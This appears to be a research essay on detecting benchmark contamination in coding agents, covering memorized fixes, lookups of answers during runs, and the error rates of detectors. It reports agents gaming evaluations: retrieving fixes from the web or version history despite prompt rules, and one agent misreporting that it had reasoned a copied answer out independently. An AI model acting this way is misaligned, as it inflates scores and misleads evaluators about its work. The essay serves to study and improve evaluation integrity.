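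Instructions often call for tests too. The standard prompt for OpenHands, the scaffold used in this project, takes the agent through eight phases, including creating tests and verifying the fix. An agent that follows this prompt will produce a log full of tests even if it is reciting a fix from memory.

A detector that flags runs with no new test file could miss most of the fixes that Kimi K2 Thinking recites. In the study by Chen, Peng and colleagues, only 8 of the model's 317 passing runs had no new test file. If the model recited 50 of those 317 fixes, the detector would catch at most 8 of them.

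Whether test results lead to further edits may be more informative than whether the agent runs tests at all. A solver's first attempt often fails, so it edits again. A remembered fix should usually pass the first time, so the tests would lead to no further edits. But many solvers also get easy fixes right the first time, so this sign would again have to be compared with unseen tasks of similar difficulty.

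The content of an agent's tests could also help detect recitation. In the five models that wrote enough test files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which check a value automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved task. An agent prints a value to learn something it doesn't know, such as what a function returns for an unusual input. An agent that is reciting a solution and tests out of habit has less to learn, so it might print less, but this is a conjecture.

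### Repeating a task in separate sessions

Song's Cross-Context Verification method, published in March 2026, is based on skipped reasoning. It gives a model the same task in several separate sessions and compares the answers. Song assumes that a model repeats a memorized answer exactly but reaches somewhat different solutions when it reasons.

Song tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five sessions each. Three tasks were suspected of contamination and came from the examples in OpenAI's audit. Another three had known problems with their tests. The last three were controls with no evidence of contamination, which fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked the most likely next token, and any variation came from small irregularities in the hardware and software.

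The five patches for a task form ten pairs. The similarity of a pair is a weighted average of the match between their syntax trees (40%), their BLEU score (30%) and a measure of how many characters one would have to change to turn one patch into the other (30%). Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of the ten pairs. If *g* is the average BLEU score between the patches and the reference patch, and *s* is the standard deviation of those five scores, then

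contamination score = 0.5 × *g* + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

A score of 0.8 or more is high, and a score from 0.6 to 0.8 is medium.

For django-11099, all five patches were identical, so the diversity and the standard deviation are both 0. Their BLEU score against the reference patch was 0.911. The contamination score is therefore 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9555, which rounds to 0.956.

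More than half of that score comes from repetition rather than resemblance to the reference. Five identical patches score 0.5 even if they look nothing like the developer's fix, and they need a BLEU score of only 0.2 to reach the medium level.

| Task | Chosen as | Diversity | BLEU | Average tokens | Score | Patches passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspect | 0.000 | 1.000 | 154 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 |
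| django-11099 | Suspect | 0.000 | 0.911 | 256 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | Test problem | 0.002 | 0.283 | 473 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.581 | 0.414 | 1,084 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | Suspect | 0.451 | 0.297 | 1,156 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.714 | 0.394 | 1,424 | 0.457 | 0 of 5 |
| django-10097 | Test problem | 0.699 | 0.354 | 1,320 | 0.429 | 0 of 5 |
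| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.592 | 0.211 | 1,164 | 0.406 | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Test problem | 0.557 | 0.093 | 1,246 | 0.368 | 0 of 5 |

### The claim of perfect separation

Song reports that the score separates contaminated tasks from genuine reasoning perfectly, with *p* ≈ 0.012. The test statistic, *U*, is the number of contaminated–genuine pairs in which the contaminated task scored lower. In the final analysis, the three contaminated tasks have the highest scores in the table, so *U* is 0. Only one of the 84 ways to choose three tasks out of nine picks the three highest scores, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/84.

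However, the score itself determined the groups. A task counted as contaminated if it scored at least 0.6, which moved astropy-13236 out of the contaminated group and astropy-7606 into it. Splitting any nine different scores at a threshold will produce two perfectly separated groups.

The fair comparison uses the labels assigned before the experiment. The suspect astropy-13236 scored lower than two non-suspects, astropy-7606 and pytest-7571, so *U* is 2. Four of the 84 possible choices of suspects give a *U* of 2 or less, so the one-tailed *p*-value is 4/84, or about 0.048. This is still some evidence that suspects score higher, but it depends entirely on two Django tasks.

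A second claim is that missing reasoning identifies contamination without error. Under the classifier's stated rule, an answer lacks reasoning if it opens with a patch and has fewer than 300 tokens, and has full reasoning if it opens with a phrase such as "Looking at". The classifier labeled all 15 answers for the top three tasks as lacking reasoning and the other 30 as having full reasoning.

The answers for astropy-7606 average 473 tokens, so they cannot all have been within the 300-token limit. The five patches were nearly identical, so probably none of the answers were. Under the rule as written, that task would not count as lacking reasoning, and the classifier would no longer match the final groups. Song acknowledges that the evaluation is partly circular and that the classifier needs testing on other problems.

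Response times add little evidence, although Song treats them as independent support. The answers for the top three tasks took 5.8 seconds on average and the others took 18.5, but the slower answers were also about four times as long, and longer answers take longer to generate.

Written reasoning doesn't rule out memory either. GPT-5.2 recalled `edit_only` in its reasoning, so a detector that treated reasoning as a sign of honest work would have cleared that run.

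### Short answers to easy tasks

Song scored patches that a model wrote from the issue text without seeing the repository. The model was not running as an agent. It had no code to search and no tests to run, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent that remembers a fix skips those steps.

Writing a patch without seeing the file does test a kind of memory. A patch applies only if its unchanged lines match the real file, and in separate runs all ten patches for the first two Django tasks applied and passed the tests. Song takes this as a sign of how precise the memorized patches were. But all five patches for astropy-13236 also applied, and that task ended up in the genuine group. A model that remembers a project's old code can write a patch that applies without remembering the fix.

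Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the pattern in the table. The model solved only the two tasks with the highest scores, and it solved none of the six in the genuine group. An easy bug gets a short, obvious answer, which at temperature 0 tends to come out the same every time, whether or not the model remembers it. In an answer of more than 1,000 tokens, small irregularities have many chances to change what follows. Easy tasks created after the model's training would be a much better control. If they also produced five identical patches and no analysis, the score would be measuring how easy a task is.

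The two Django tasks are easier still, because Augustin and Grosse had already suggested fixes in the issues the tasks are based on. A model could give the same short answer in every session by following those suggestions.

For django-11099, the patches could help decide between the explanations. Their BLEU score of 0.911 shows that they differ from the reference patch, but it doesn't show where. If the model's five identical patches start the pattern with Grosse's `\A`, the model was probably following the ticket. Starting it with `^`, as the merged version does, would be some evidence of memory.

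## Was the answer remembered, looked up or given in the task?

A published fix in an agent's patch can come from memory, the issue text, a stray file on the machine, or a web page the agent opened. For example, an agent that starts its username pattern with Grosse's `\A` probably took it from the ticket. A similarity score can't tell these sources apart because the patch is the same in each case. The action log often can, because reading the fix leaves a record there, unlike recalling it from memory.

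### Tracing a match to its source

Because memory leaves no record, an auditor has to look for the other sources first and infer memory from whatever they fail to explain.

1. List the arbitrary details that the agent's patch shares with the published fix. If there are none, stop.
2. Search the prompt for each detail, including the issue, any comments supplied with it, and whatever the scaffold added. If a detail is there, the task gave it away.
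3. Search everything the agent read before it first wrote the detail. If the detail was in the project's ordinary source code, the agent probably copied the local style. If it was on a web page, in later version history or in another copy of the software, the agent looked it up.
4. Check the log for gaps, such as a page the agent opened whose contents the log omits. If a gap could hide the source, leave the detail unexplained.
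5. Ask whether a solver could have worked out the detail or hit on it by chance.
6. Attribute what remains to memory.

The verdict applies to each detail of a patch separately, because an agent could take a function's name from the issue, copy its error handling from a neighbouring file, and write the comment above it from memory.

A case in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) illustrates the procedure. Compagna works at Endor Labs, which sells software security tools and runs a benchmark of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had to rewrite a missing function in Mako, a Python template library. Its version matched the published one character for character, including a comment mentioning issue number 366.

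The comment is distinctive because nobody could work out its issue number from the code (step 1). A description of what the function should do is unlikely to contain the number, though an auditor would check (step 2). The log shows that the agent, before writing anything, found an installed copy of Mako in a folder used for testing and displayed the finished function (step 3). The agent had looked the answer up, so the auditor can stop there. If the log had been complete and shown no such read, the same patch would have been strong evidence that the agent had remembered the answer.

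The agent instead wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the log that the copy could have confirmed. Independent reasoning also would not have produced the reference to issue 366. An agent's explanation of where its answer came from therefore needs to be checked against the order of events in the log.

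### Answers in the issue text

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4, running in the SWE-agent scaffold, had written and that had passed SWE-bench tasks. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. In sympy-16669, a task from the algebra library SymPy, the reporter had included the exact code for the fix. The share was also 33% for SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112 passing patches).

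GPT-4 is long out of date, but agents given these tasks today still get the same issue texts. A close match on such a task is poor evidence that the agent remembered the answer. It also isn't evidence that the agent copied from the issue, because the researchers recorded what the issue contained, not what the agent did with it. They also treated the comments as part of the agent's input. If a set-up leaves the comments out, a fix suggested only there isn't given in the task.

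The researchers also excluded 78 patches that had passed only because the tests were weak. GPT-4's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% according to the abstract, or to 5.49% according to the main text. The lower figure matches their counts, since the 91 remaining patches are 3.97% of 2,294 tasks.

A task can also determine the answer without stating it. In *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), Compagna describes a two-line patch for django-rest-registration that was identical to the published fix. The task description named the two attributes the agent had to set. The file already contained the method for computing one of them, and other code there determined how to use the result. The log shows the agent reading that file, reproducing the error, writing the two lines and running the tests. Endor Labs cleared the run, which seems right because there was hardly any other way to write the patch.

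### Answers found during the run

The standard account of lookups comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines solution contamination as cases "where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". The information must go beyond both what the benchmark's makers intended and what would be available in the real setting. For example, a developer fixing a bug could read the issue but not a future version of the code. By that definition, a fix suggested in the issue is not solution contamination, although Aleithan and colleagues call it a leak.

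CAISI separates looking up an answer from contamination of the training data. An agent can look up the solution to a task published after the model's release, which the model could not have memorized. New tasks therefore protect a benchmark against recitation but not against lookups. Cutting off the network and removing later history protects against lookups, but the model can still recite a solution it memorized in training.

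CAISI used a language model to search its old logs and had people check the successful cases it found. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 used a newer version of the code to solve two of 498 tasks. In one log, o3 wrote that it was downloading the change for "a lesson". Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at later changes in the version history, but never at the fix for its own task. Lookups accounted for at least 0.1% of all Verified logs, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some.

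The numbers are very different for newer models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a June 2026 audit by Cursor, whose coding agent and model, Composer 2.5, compete with the products it audited. An auditing agent examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and the full trajectory but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not bias its judgement. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

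In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history. A detector that measured only similarity to the reference patch would probably have counted many of these runs as recited. They could easily show the other two signs as well, because an agent that has just read the fix knows which file to edit and has less reason to test.

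Cursor then removed the version history, blocked most network access, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If 63% of Opus's passes came from lookups, those passes made up about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points under the restrictions. So Opus could probably have passed roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

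The agent may have passed some of those tasks from memory, since SWE-bench Pro draws on public projects and blocking web access does not remove what a model learned in training. The 73.0% score therefore excludes most lookups but may still include recitation. The stricter set-up may also have lowered the score by blocking documentation that the agent would have used legitimately.

Jain reports no error rate for the auditor and notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. The model tried to find the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later version history. Cursor's commercial interest is a reason for caution, though it reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,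 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the version history.

An attempted lookup is not enough to explain a match, so step 3 depends on the output that came back. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen problems in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, first in the version history and then more widely across the machine. An auditor who only counted suspicious commands would have attributed any match to lookups that found nothing.

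These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which suggests that models search for a fix when they can't produce one. So a search is some evidence that the agent did not remember the fix at that point. But an agent that opens the right pull request without having seen its number in the issue or a search result may have remembered where the fix was and then looked it up.

### Endor Labs' review

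Endor Labs has published the largest set of verdicts attributing individual runs to memory. Its benchmark, the Agent Security League, uses tasks from SusVibes, a project at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of the 200 tasks starts from a past security fix in a Python project (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). The SusVibes team removed the affected feature, and the agent has to reimplement it from a description, the rest of the code and the functional tests. The agent can't see the security tests and isn't told that the feature once had a vulnerability.

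The projects' version histories still contained the fixes. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used that history in 163 of the 200 tasks. Endor Labs therefore added stricter rules to the prompt, including that the agent's solution "MUST be based entirely on your own reasoning and understanding of the codebase". The prompt also forbids reading the version history for fixes, searching the web for the project's code, copying from remote repositories, and "any other method of recovering an existing fix".

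Compagna treats recall as a breach of that last rule, but it is doubtful whether a model can obey it. He suggests in *Recall, not reasoning* that more explicit guidance about memorization might be worthwhile, but writes in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that no prompt instruction can prevent recall. Running the same model with and without such guidance would show whether it helps.

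The June 2026 review looked for details in the patches that the agents had no apparent way to derive. The strongest signals were long copied comments, unusual phrasing, typos, exact configuration names, and CVE numbers (the public identifiers of known vulnerabilities) that were missing from the prompt.

Compagna's main example is a task from plone.namedfile, a file-handling package for the Plone publishing system. The agent's patch reproduced the security imports from the published fix, the logic for allowing or blocking file types, and a comment beginning "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline". None of this was in the task description, and the reviewing program attributed it, with high confidence, to training.

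Memory is the most likely explanation, but the published account doesn't complete step 3. An installed package might have contained the same comment, as one did in the Mako case. To rule this out, an auditor would need to search the agent's earlier reads for the comment.

Compagna gives fuller evidence for some of Claude Fable 5's runs. On a task from the numerical library NumPy, the model read a single file and then reproduced all 34 lines of the reference patch, including its odd comments. On a task from python-rsa, an encryption library, it cited CVE-2020-13757, a vulnerability identifier that appears in neither the task description nor the codebase.

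The CVE number is good evidence that the model recognized the vulnerability, but weaker evidence that it recited the code. Security bulletins also list these numbers, so a model could know about the flaw and still write its own fix. The NumPy match is much harder to explain that way.

Even a word-for-word match may not show that the model remembered the security fix, because the agent has to restore a whole feature and much of that feature's code may be older than the fix. A model that remembers the old code is still reciting part of the answer, which could help it pass the functional tests. It would pass the security tests only if it also remembered or worked out the fix.

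### How many cases, and how many mistakes

The review confirmed 182 cases of what Endor Labs calls cheating. It attributed 137 to training recall and 6 to fixed copies in the workspace, which leaves 39 for version history and the web. However, the post's counts for individual agents add up to 202, and Compagna doesn't explain the difference.

The mix of sources depends heavily on the model. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had 38 confirmed cases, 33 of them recall. Endor Labs' *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* lists eight cases for that model, six of them workspace copies and two recall. The scaffold matters too. Compagna (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that Codex confines the agent to one folder and a set of approved commands, which blocks the easy ways to look up a fix. The review program flagged 16 of Astra's runs and cleared them all.

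"Confirmed" here means that a language model inspected a flagged run and judged it to be cheating. Endor Labs does not report how often those judgments are wrong. Its posts also omit how many cases people checked independently, how closely reviewers agreed, how many recited runs the program misses, and what share of runs it would flag on tasks whose fixes the tested model could not have seen.

There are hints of mistakes in both directions. Two of Fable 5's successful patches, for the libraries jwcrypto and lxml, were so close to the published fixes that Compagna could not rule out memorization. He still counted them as successes because the wording differed and the agent's reasoning seemed to derive the repair, but a model could reword a fix it remembers. In July 2026 Endor Labs reported no confirmed cases for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, but in September it listed one. The combination's security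 score had also dropped from 23.5% to 20.1%, a larger drop than removing one run can explain.

A newer category, "recall-then-diverge", is easier to dispute. It covers runs in which the model supposedly remembered the structure of the fix and then wrote it differently. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) attributes 16 of the model's 17 confirmed cases to recall and places 12 of them in this category. Because the final patch may no longer look like a copy, the program now examines the sequence of edits, including how suddenly code resembling the fix appears. This is sensible, but good solvers also arrive at similar structures independently.

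Endor Labs has a commercial stake as well. Its leaderboard page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, advertises the company's own product as "the security harness your coding agent is missing". Low security scores help sell such a product, and removing recalled passes lowers the scores. Endor Labs also published a post in May 2026 about working with Cursor, whose agent it ranks. Readers can check a copied comment against the public fix, but they have to trust the company for the totals.

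### What the verdicts did to the scores

Endor Labs stops counting a pass once it confirms that the agent cheated. The June review also corrected the security scoring, which had counted failed tests without checking which ones failed. In one task from the image library Pillow, an agent had received credit for a secure fix even though the security test failed. The table shows the combined effect of these changes on the four newest agents.

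| Agent and model | Functional score | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% → 79.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% → 75.4% | 16.3% → 14.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% → 73.7% | 23.5% → 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 20.7% |

Cursor with Opus 4.8 had the highest security score before the review, but Cursor with GPT-5.5 was ahead afterwards, having risen from 23.5% to 24.0%. Among the older entries, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, dropping 11.2 points on function and 4.5 on security. Codex with GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points on security, presumably from the corrected scoring, because discounting passes could not have raised its score. Compagna says the newly detected cheating caused most of the changes, but the June figures don't separate its effect from that of the corrected scoring.

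His September post isolates memorization, which matters for whether removing recalled passes is fair. With those passes included, Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on security, 46.4% to 41.3%. Without them, Fable 5.1 leads 37.4% to 32.4%. The percentages fit 179 tasks, so the removal took 25 security passes from Opus 5 and 7 from Fable 5.1. If the judge wrongly labeled nine of those 25 as recalled and was right about all seven, the two models would be tied.

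## Building a detector and measuring its errors

A few wrong verdicts can change a ranking, so researchers need to measure a detector's error rate. This is harder than building the detector, because a program can compute the signs of recitation from any complete log, but researchers rarely know whether the agent in a run remembered the fix.

### From a log to a probability

The first step is to turn the log into a list of events. Shu and colleagues use a separate adapter for each scaffold to sort every action into one of nine types: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigating, fetching and reasoning. Each event also has a target, such as a file path or a search query. Their program records when the agent first read and first changed a file from the reference patch. It can usually also identify the function each changed passage belongs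 to, so a detector can check whether the agent went straight to the right function and not just the right file.

A recitation detector must also keep the full output of every event, including any sub-agent logs, because the agent may have learned a matching detail or the location of the fix from that output.

The detector then sets aside runs that can be explained without recitation because the task gave the fix away or the agent looked it up. For each remaining run, it separately records whether the first source edit was a direct hit, which arbitrary details match the reference patch but have no source in the log, and whether the agent skipped a test it needed.

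None of these signs means much until we know how often it also appears in genuine runs, where the agent derived the answer. That rate depends heavily on the task. Shu and colleagues found that agents made ten or more searches and reads in a row, without editing or testing anything, in 34% of runs on tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes and 68% of runs on tasks that take more than an hour. A short search is therefore much less surprising on an easy task.

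One standard way to adjust for this is logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × difficulty + *c* × patch length + *d* × clues in the issue + *h*

Here *p* is the probability that a genuine run shows the sign, and *h* is a constant for each combination of model and scaffold. Researchers would estimate *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *h* from runs on unseen tasks. Patch length should be the length of the reference patch, since the agent's own patch is part of what the detector evaluates.

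Researchers need a measure of task difficulty that memorization can't affect, such as human estimates of how long a fix takes. If they used the pass rates of current models instead, a hard task that every model had memorized would look easy. Adjusting for difficulty would then make a short search on that task look normal, and the detector would miss it.

### What two signs are worth together

The last step combines the signs into a probability. The likelihood ratio of a sign is its frequency in recited runs divided by its frequency in genuine runs. Multiplying the prior odds of recitation by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the sign.

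All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the base rate of recitation is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Agents edit directly in 80% of recited runs and 30% of genuine ones, so the likelihood ratio for a direct edit is 2.67. Seeing a direct edit therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

Suppose the patch is also a near-copy of the reference, which happens in 70% of recited runs and 5% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 14. If the two signs are independent within each group, meaning that one is equally common whether or not the other is present, the odds rise to 9.3 and the probability to 90%.

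But the signs may well be linked in genuine runs. When a bug has an easy one-line fix, an agent is more likely to edit directly, and there are few ways to write the patch. Suppose the agent also edits directly in 90% of the genuine runs that produce a near-copy. Both signs then appear in 4.5% of genuine runs, three times as often as if they were independent, and the probability of recitation is only 76%. The table shows the same calculation as counts from 1,000 runs.

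| Signs present | Recited runs (of 200) | Genuine runs (of 800) | Probability of recitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Both, if independent | 112 | 12 | 90% |
| Both, if linked in genuine runs | 112 | 36 | 76% |

In the linked case, the direct edit adds no evidence of recitation beyond the near-copy. A near-copy would appear in 140 recited and 40 genuine runs, so on its own it gives a 78% probability of recitation. A direct edit lowers that probability slightly, because direct editing is more common among genuine near-copies (90%) than among recited ones (80%). A detector that only counted signs would wrongly raise the probability.

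Adjusting for patch length removes much of the problem. Suppose that, among runs with both signs, 30 of the 112 recited runs and 34 of the 36 genuine runs were one-line fixes. The probability of recitation, 76% overall, would then be 47% (30 of 64) for one-line fixes and 98% (82 of 84) for longer patches.

The base rate matters just as much. If only 5% of runs were recited, the linked signs would give a probability of about 40% instead of 76%. A detector with the same likelihood ratios could therefore be fairly reliable when it flags runs on a leaked benchmark but wrong about most of the runs it flags on a fresh one.

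To find the base rate of recitation on public tasks, researchers need some runs that they know are recitations, as well as a control set of unseen tasks. They can use the known recitations to measure how often recited runs show a given sign, which affects the estimate. Suppose a sign appears in 30% of runs on public tasks and 20% of runs on unseen ones. The base rate on the public tasks is 12.5% if every recited run shows the sign, but 25% if only 60% of them do.

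### Five ways to get labels

Researchers could get labels in at least five ways, none of which sorts ordinary runs of a commercial model completely into recited and genuine.

| Method | What it can label | What it can't label |
|---|---|---|
| Train an open model on some tasks and not others | Which tasks the model saw | Which of those tasks it recited in a given run |
| Compare tasks from before and after a training cutoff | Later tasks as unseen | Earlier tasks as remembered |
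| Alter the tasks | Runs that use details found only in the original | Runs on the original task |
| Have people audit the logs | Runs with copied details that have no other source | Recited patches with no such detail |
| Take away the agent's tools | Answers the model can give without doing the work | Whether it recalls them when it has tools |

Tasks from after the cutoff are the best source of genuine runs for measuring false-positive rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 genuine runs with none flagged, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 59 (0.95^59 is about 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 runs with none flagged. The runs should be on different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to produce the same errors.

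Graders that miss some flawed runs raise the number of clean logs needed further. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ruling out a flaw in 5% or more of a benchmark's runs takes about 75 clean logs if human graders catch 80% of the flawed runs, and about 120 if an automated scanner catches half.

Altered tasks can produce a few clear positives, such as runs in which the agent uses a name from the original code. But an agent that remembers the fix can also adapt it to the new names, so a run without the old names isn't necessarily genuine.

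Human audits have a similar gap, which can distort the measured error rate. If all the runs that auditors label "recited" contain odd comments, a detector that looks only for such comments will appear to find every recitation, though it may miss most of them.

The labels should therefore include a category for runs that auditors can't decide. Wu and colleagues, in their audit of how researchers judge patches, recommend keeping uncertain judgements and recording the decision rules and disagreements. Evaluators could then report the detector's error rate twice, once counting the uncertain runs as recited and once counting them as genuine. If the two rates are far apart, the detector's measured accuracy depends largely on how the uncertain runs are judged.

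### Training a model on the answers

The cleanest labels would come from an experiment that controls what the model learns. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to do this for models that answer questions. It mixed three copies of each chosen benchmark question, with a worked answer from a stronger model, into 10,000 clean training examples.

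For coding agents, researchers could start with tasks newer than the model's training data and split them randomly in half. They would train one copy of the model on the fixes for the first half and another copy on the fixes for the second half, then run both copies on every task. Each task would have a run by a copy that had seen the fix and a run by a copy that had not, so task difficulty would be the same in the two groups of runs. Both copies would also have had the same amount of extra training.

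Training two copies matters because contamination can change a model's score on questions it has not seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 51.2% on a held-out set before any extra training. Clean training raised this to 59.0%, and contaminated training on other questions raised it to 68.9%. The model had apparently learned something about the benchmark that carried over to new questions. A coding model might likewise learn where a project keeps its files. Comparing the two copies on the same task would largely cancel out this general learning, whereas comparing the trained copy with the original model would mix it with memory of particular fixes.

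Even this design labels runs by exposure rather than recitation, because a model may see a fix and not learn it, or learn it and still work out the answer. Suppose that direct editing occurs in 55% of exposed runs and 30% of unexposed ones (invented numbers again). If the agent recited the fix in half of the exposed runs, and the other half matched the unexposed rate, the rate among recited runs would be 80%. If it recited the fix in all of them, the rate would be 55%. Asking each copy to reproduce the fixes outside a scored run would help narrow this range, although a copy that can recall a fix may not have used it during the run.

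In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to detect maths problems that a model had seen in training. The classifier uses the model's internal preferences for each digit of an answer, measured layer by layer. They expected a model to settle on a remembered answer in earlier layers. They labelled old competition problems as contaminated if a model could complete the problem text word for word, and took clean problems from sets that they describe as newer than the models. On unaltered problems, the classifier caught 88% to 96% of the contaminated examples, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of the clean ones.

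He and colleagues then kept the classifier fixed and trained a model repeatedly on a chosen set of problems. The share of problem texts that the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, while the share of problems that the classifier flagged rose only from 2.2% to 45.1%.

The rise is good evidence that the classifier responds to exposure. The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. The model may remember a problem's wording without remembering its answer. The classifier may also have learned to tell the old competitions from the new ones, which would help on the main test but not in the experiment. A coding detector trained on old Django tasks and new tasks from other projects could similarly learn to tell the projects apart. LogitTrace needs access to a model's internal layers, so outsiders can't use it on commercial models, and it does not read agents' actions.

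How recitation looks also depends on the form of the training material. Large models probably learned many fixes from the web as patches alone. An agent trained on complete successful runs may also memorize the searches and tests, and its recitations will then look like careful work.

### Taking away the tools

In some fields, researchers can detect remembered answers by making it impossible to work them out. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 111 tasks that involve reproducing numerical results from 20 published astrophysics papers. One task is to count the stars in a large catalogue that meet four conditions. The agent receives the data, tools for running code, and the paper with the relevant values removed.

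To measure memory, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made each model submit its best guess for every task, which they call the no-computation baseline. A model can't count 864,268 stars without running code, so one that gives the right number has probably seen it before. The models answered correctly between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time, and Ye and colleagues concluded that leakage was not a concern in their set-up.

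That conclusion is too optimistic for some of the models. OpenAI's o3 scored 16% with its tools and about 8% without them, and o4-mini scored 14% with tools and 7% to 8% without. If the two scores are comparable, up to half of these models' successes may have been answers they could give without doing the work. The possible share is much smaller for GPT-5, which scored 18% with tools and about 2% without.

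The baseline can overestimate or underestimate recall. Some correct answers may be informed guesses, since the agent only has to come within a set tolerance of the published value. A model might also recall more once it has loaded the data and seen familiar names, and Ye and colleagues caution that their figure is not a strict upper bound. Like OpenAI's questioning of models about SWE-bench, the baseline labels a combination of model and task, so it can't establish that an agent with working tools submitted the remembered number instead of computing it.

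The method works much less well for bug fixes, because a model can often derive a patch by reading. Many agents don't need to execute any code to fix most of the SWE-bench tasks they can solve. Removing access to the repository as well as code execution would make it harder to derive a patch, but an issue that describes the bug clearly may still contain enough information to do so.

A related check compares a single answer with a full agent run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) applies it to 30 public machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. It argues that a model that had memorized a winning solution should do nearly as well in one attempt as in a long run with feedback. The full runs did clearly better, which is evidence against complete recall, but an agent could still remember the main idea of a solution and use the feedback to tune it.

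The same study sets a threshold for near-copies in a better way. It compared human solutions with one another and flagged an agent's solution only if, on two separate measures, it was more similar to a human solution than 95% of the human pairs were to each other. None of 924,750 comparisons passed both thresholds. A detector for bug fixes would need a similar baseline, built from fixes that several engineers wrote independently for the same bugs.

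### Agents that have seen the answer

No published study appears to have tested a trajectory detector on agents deliberately trained on the solutions. The closest work is by Mohl and colleagues, who built scanners (language models instructed to find a particular flaw in a log) for several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. One scanner checks for access to the correct answer, which is defined to include apparent memorization.

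The researchers found few clear violations in ordinary logs, so they created some by modifying prompts and task environments. They used these artificial cases only to develop the scanners. The final test compared the scanners with human judgements of 742 ordinary logs. The scanners found real problems in five benchmarks but missed others, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks and models. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have made the two agree more often.

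A planted answer also simulates memorization poorly, because the scanner can read it in the prompt or the environment. The scanner can read leaked files and web search results too, so grouping them with memorization makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret, since a scanner could score well by finding every leaked file while missing every recitation.

Runs in which the agent reads the fix are still useful for testing parts of a detector. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) identifies such runs on SWE-bench Pro by searching for the command that displays the reference patch in the version history. GPT-5.4 ran this command and passed on 5.3% of all tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.7%. The benchmark has 731 tasks, so each model has more than 30 runs in which it certainly saw the answer before finishing.

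If a near-copy detector failed to flag most of these runs, it would probably also miss recited ones. Researchers could also see whether agents test less after reading a fix than before. They couldn't learn how much an agent explores when it remembers the answer from the start, because these agents had to find it.

Giving the agent part of the answer at the start comes closer. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added facts from the reference solution to the prompt, such as the file, function and lines to change, to measure how much each one raises the success rate. Researchers could compare its logs from runs with and without the location to estimate how much searching an agent skips when it already knows where to go. The estimate would probably be too high for memory, because the prompt told the agent to trust the information fully, while an agent may be less sure of something it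 half remembers and check it.

### How well models read logs

Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so a language model usually makes the final judgement, as at Endor Labs. Nobody has published a good measurement of how well models recognize recitation, but there is one for a related problem, reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes.

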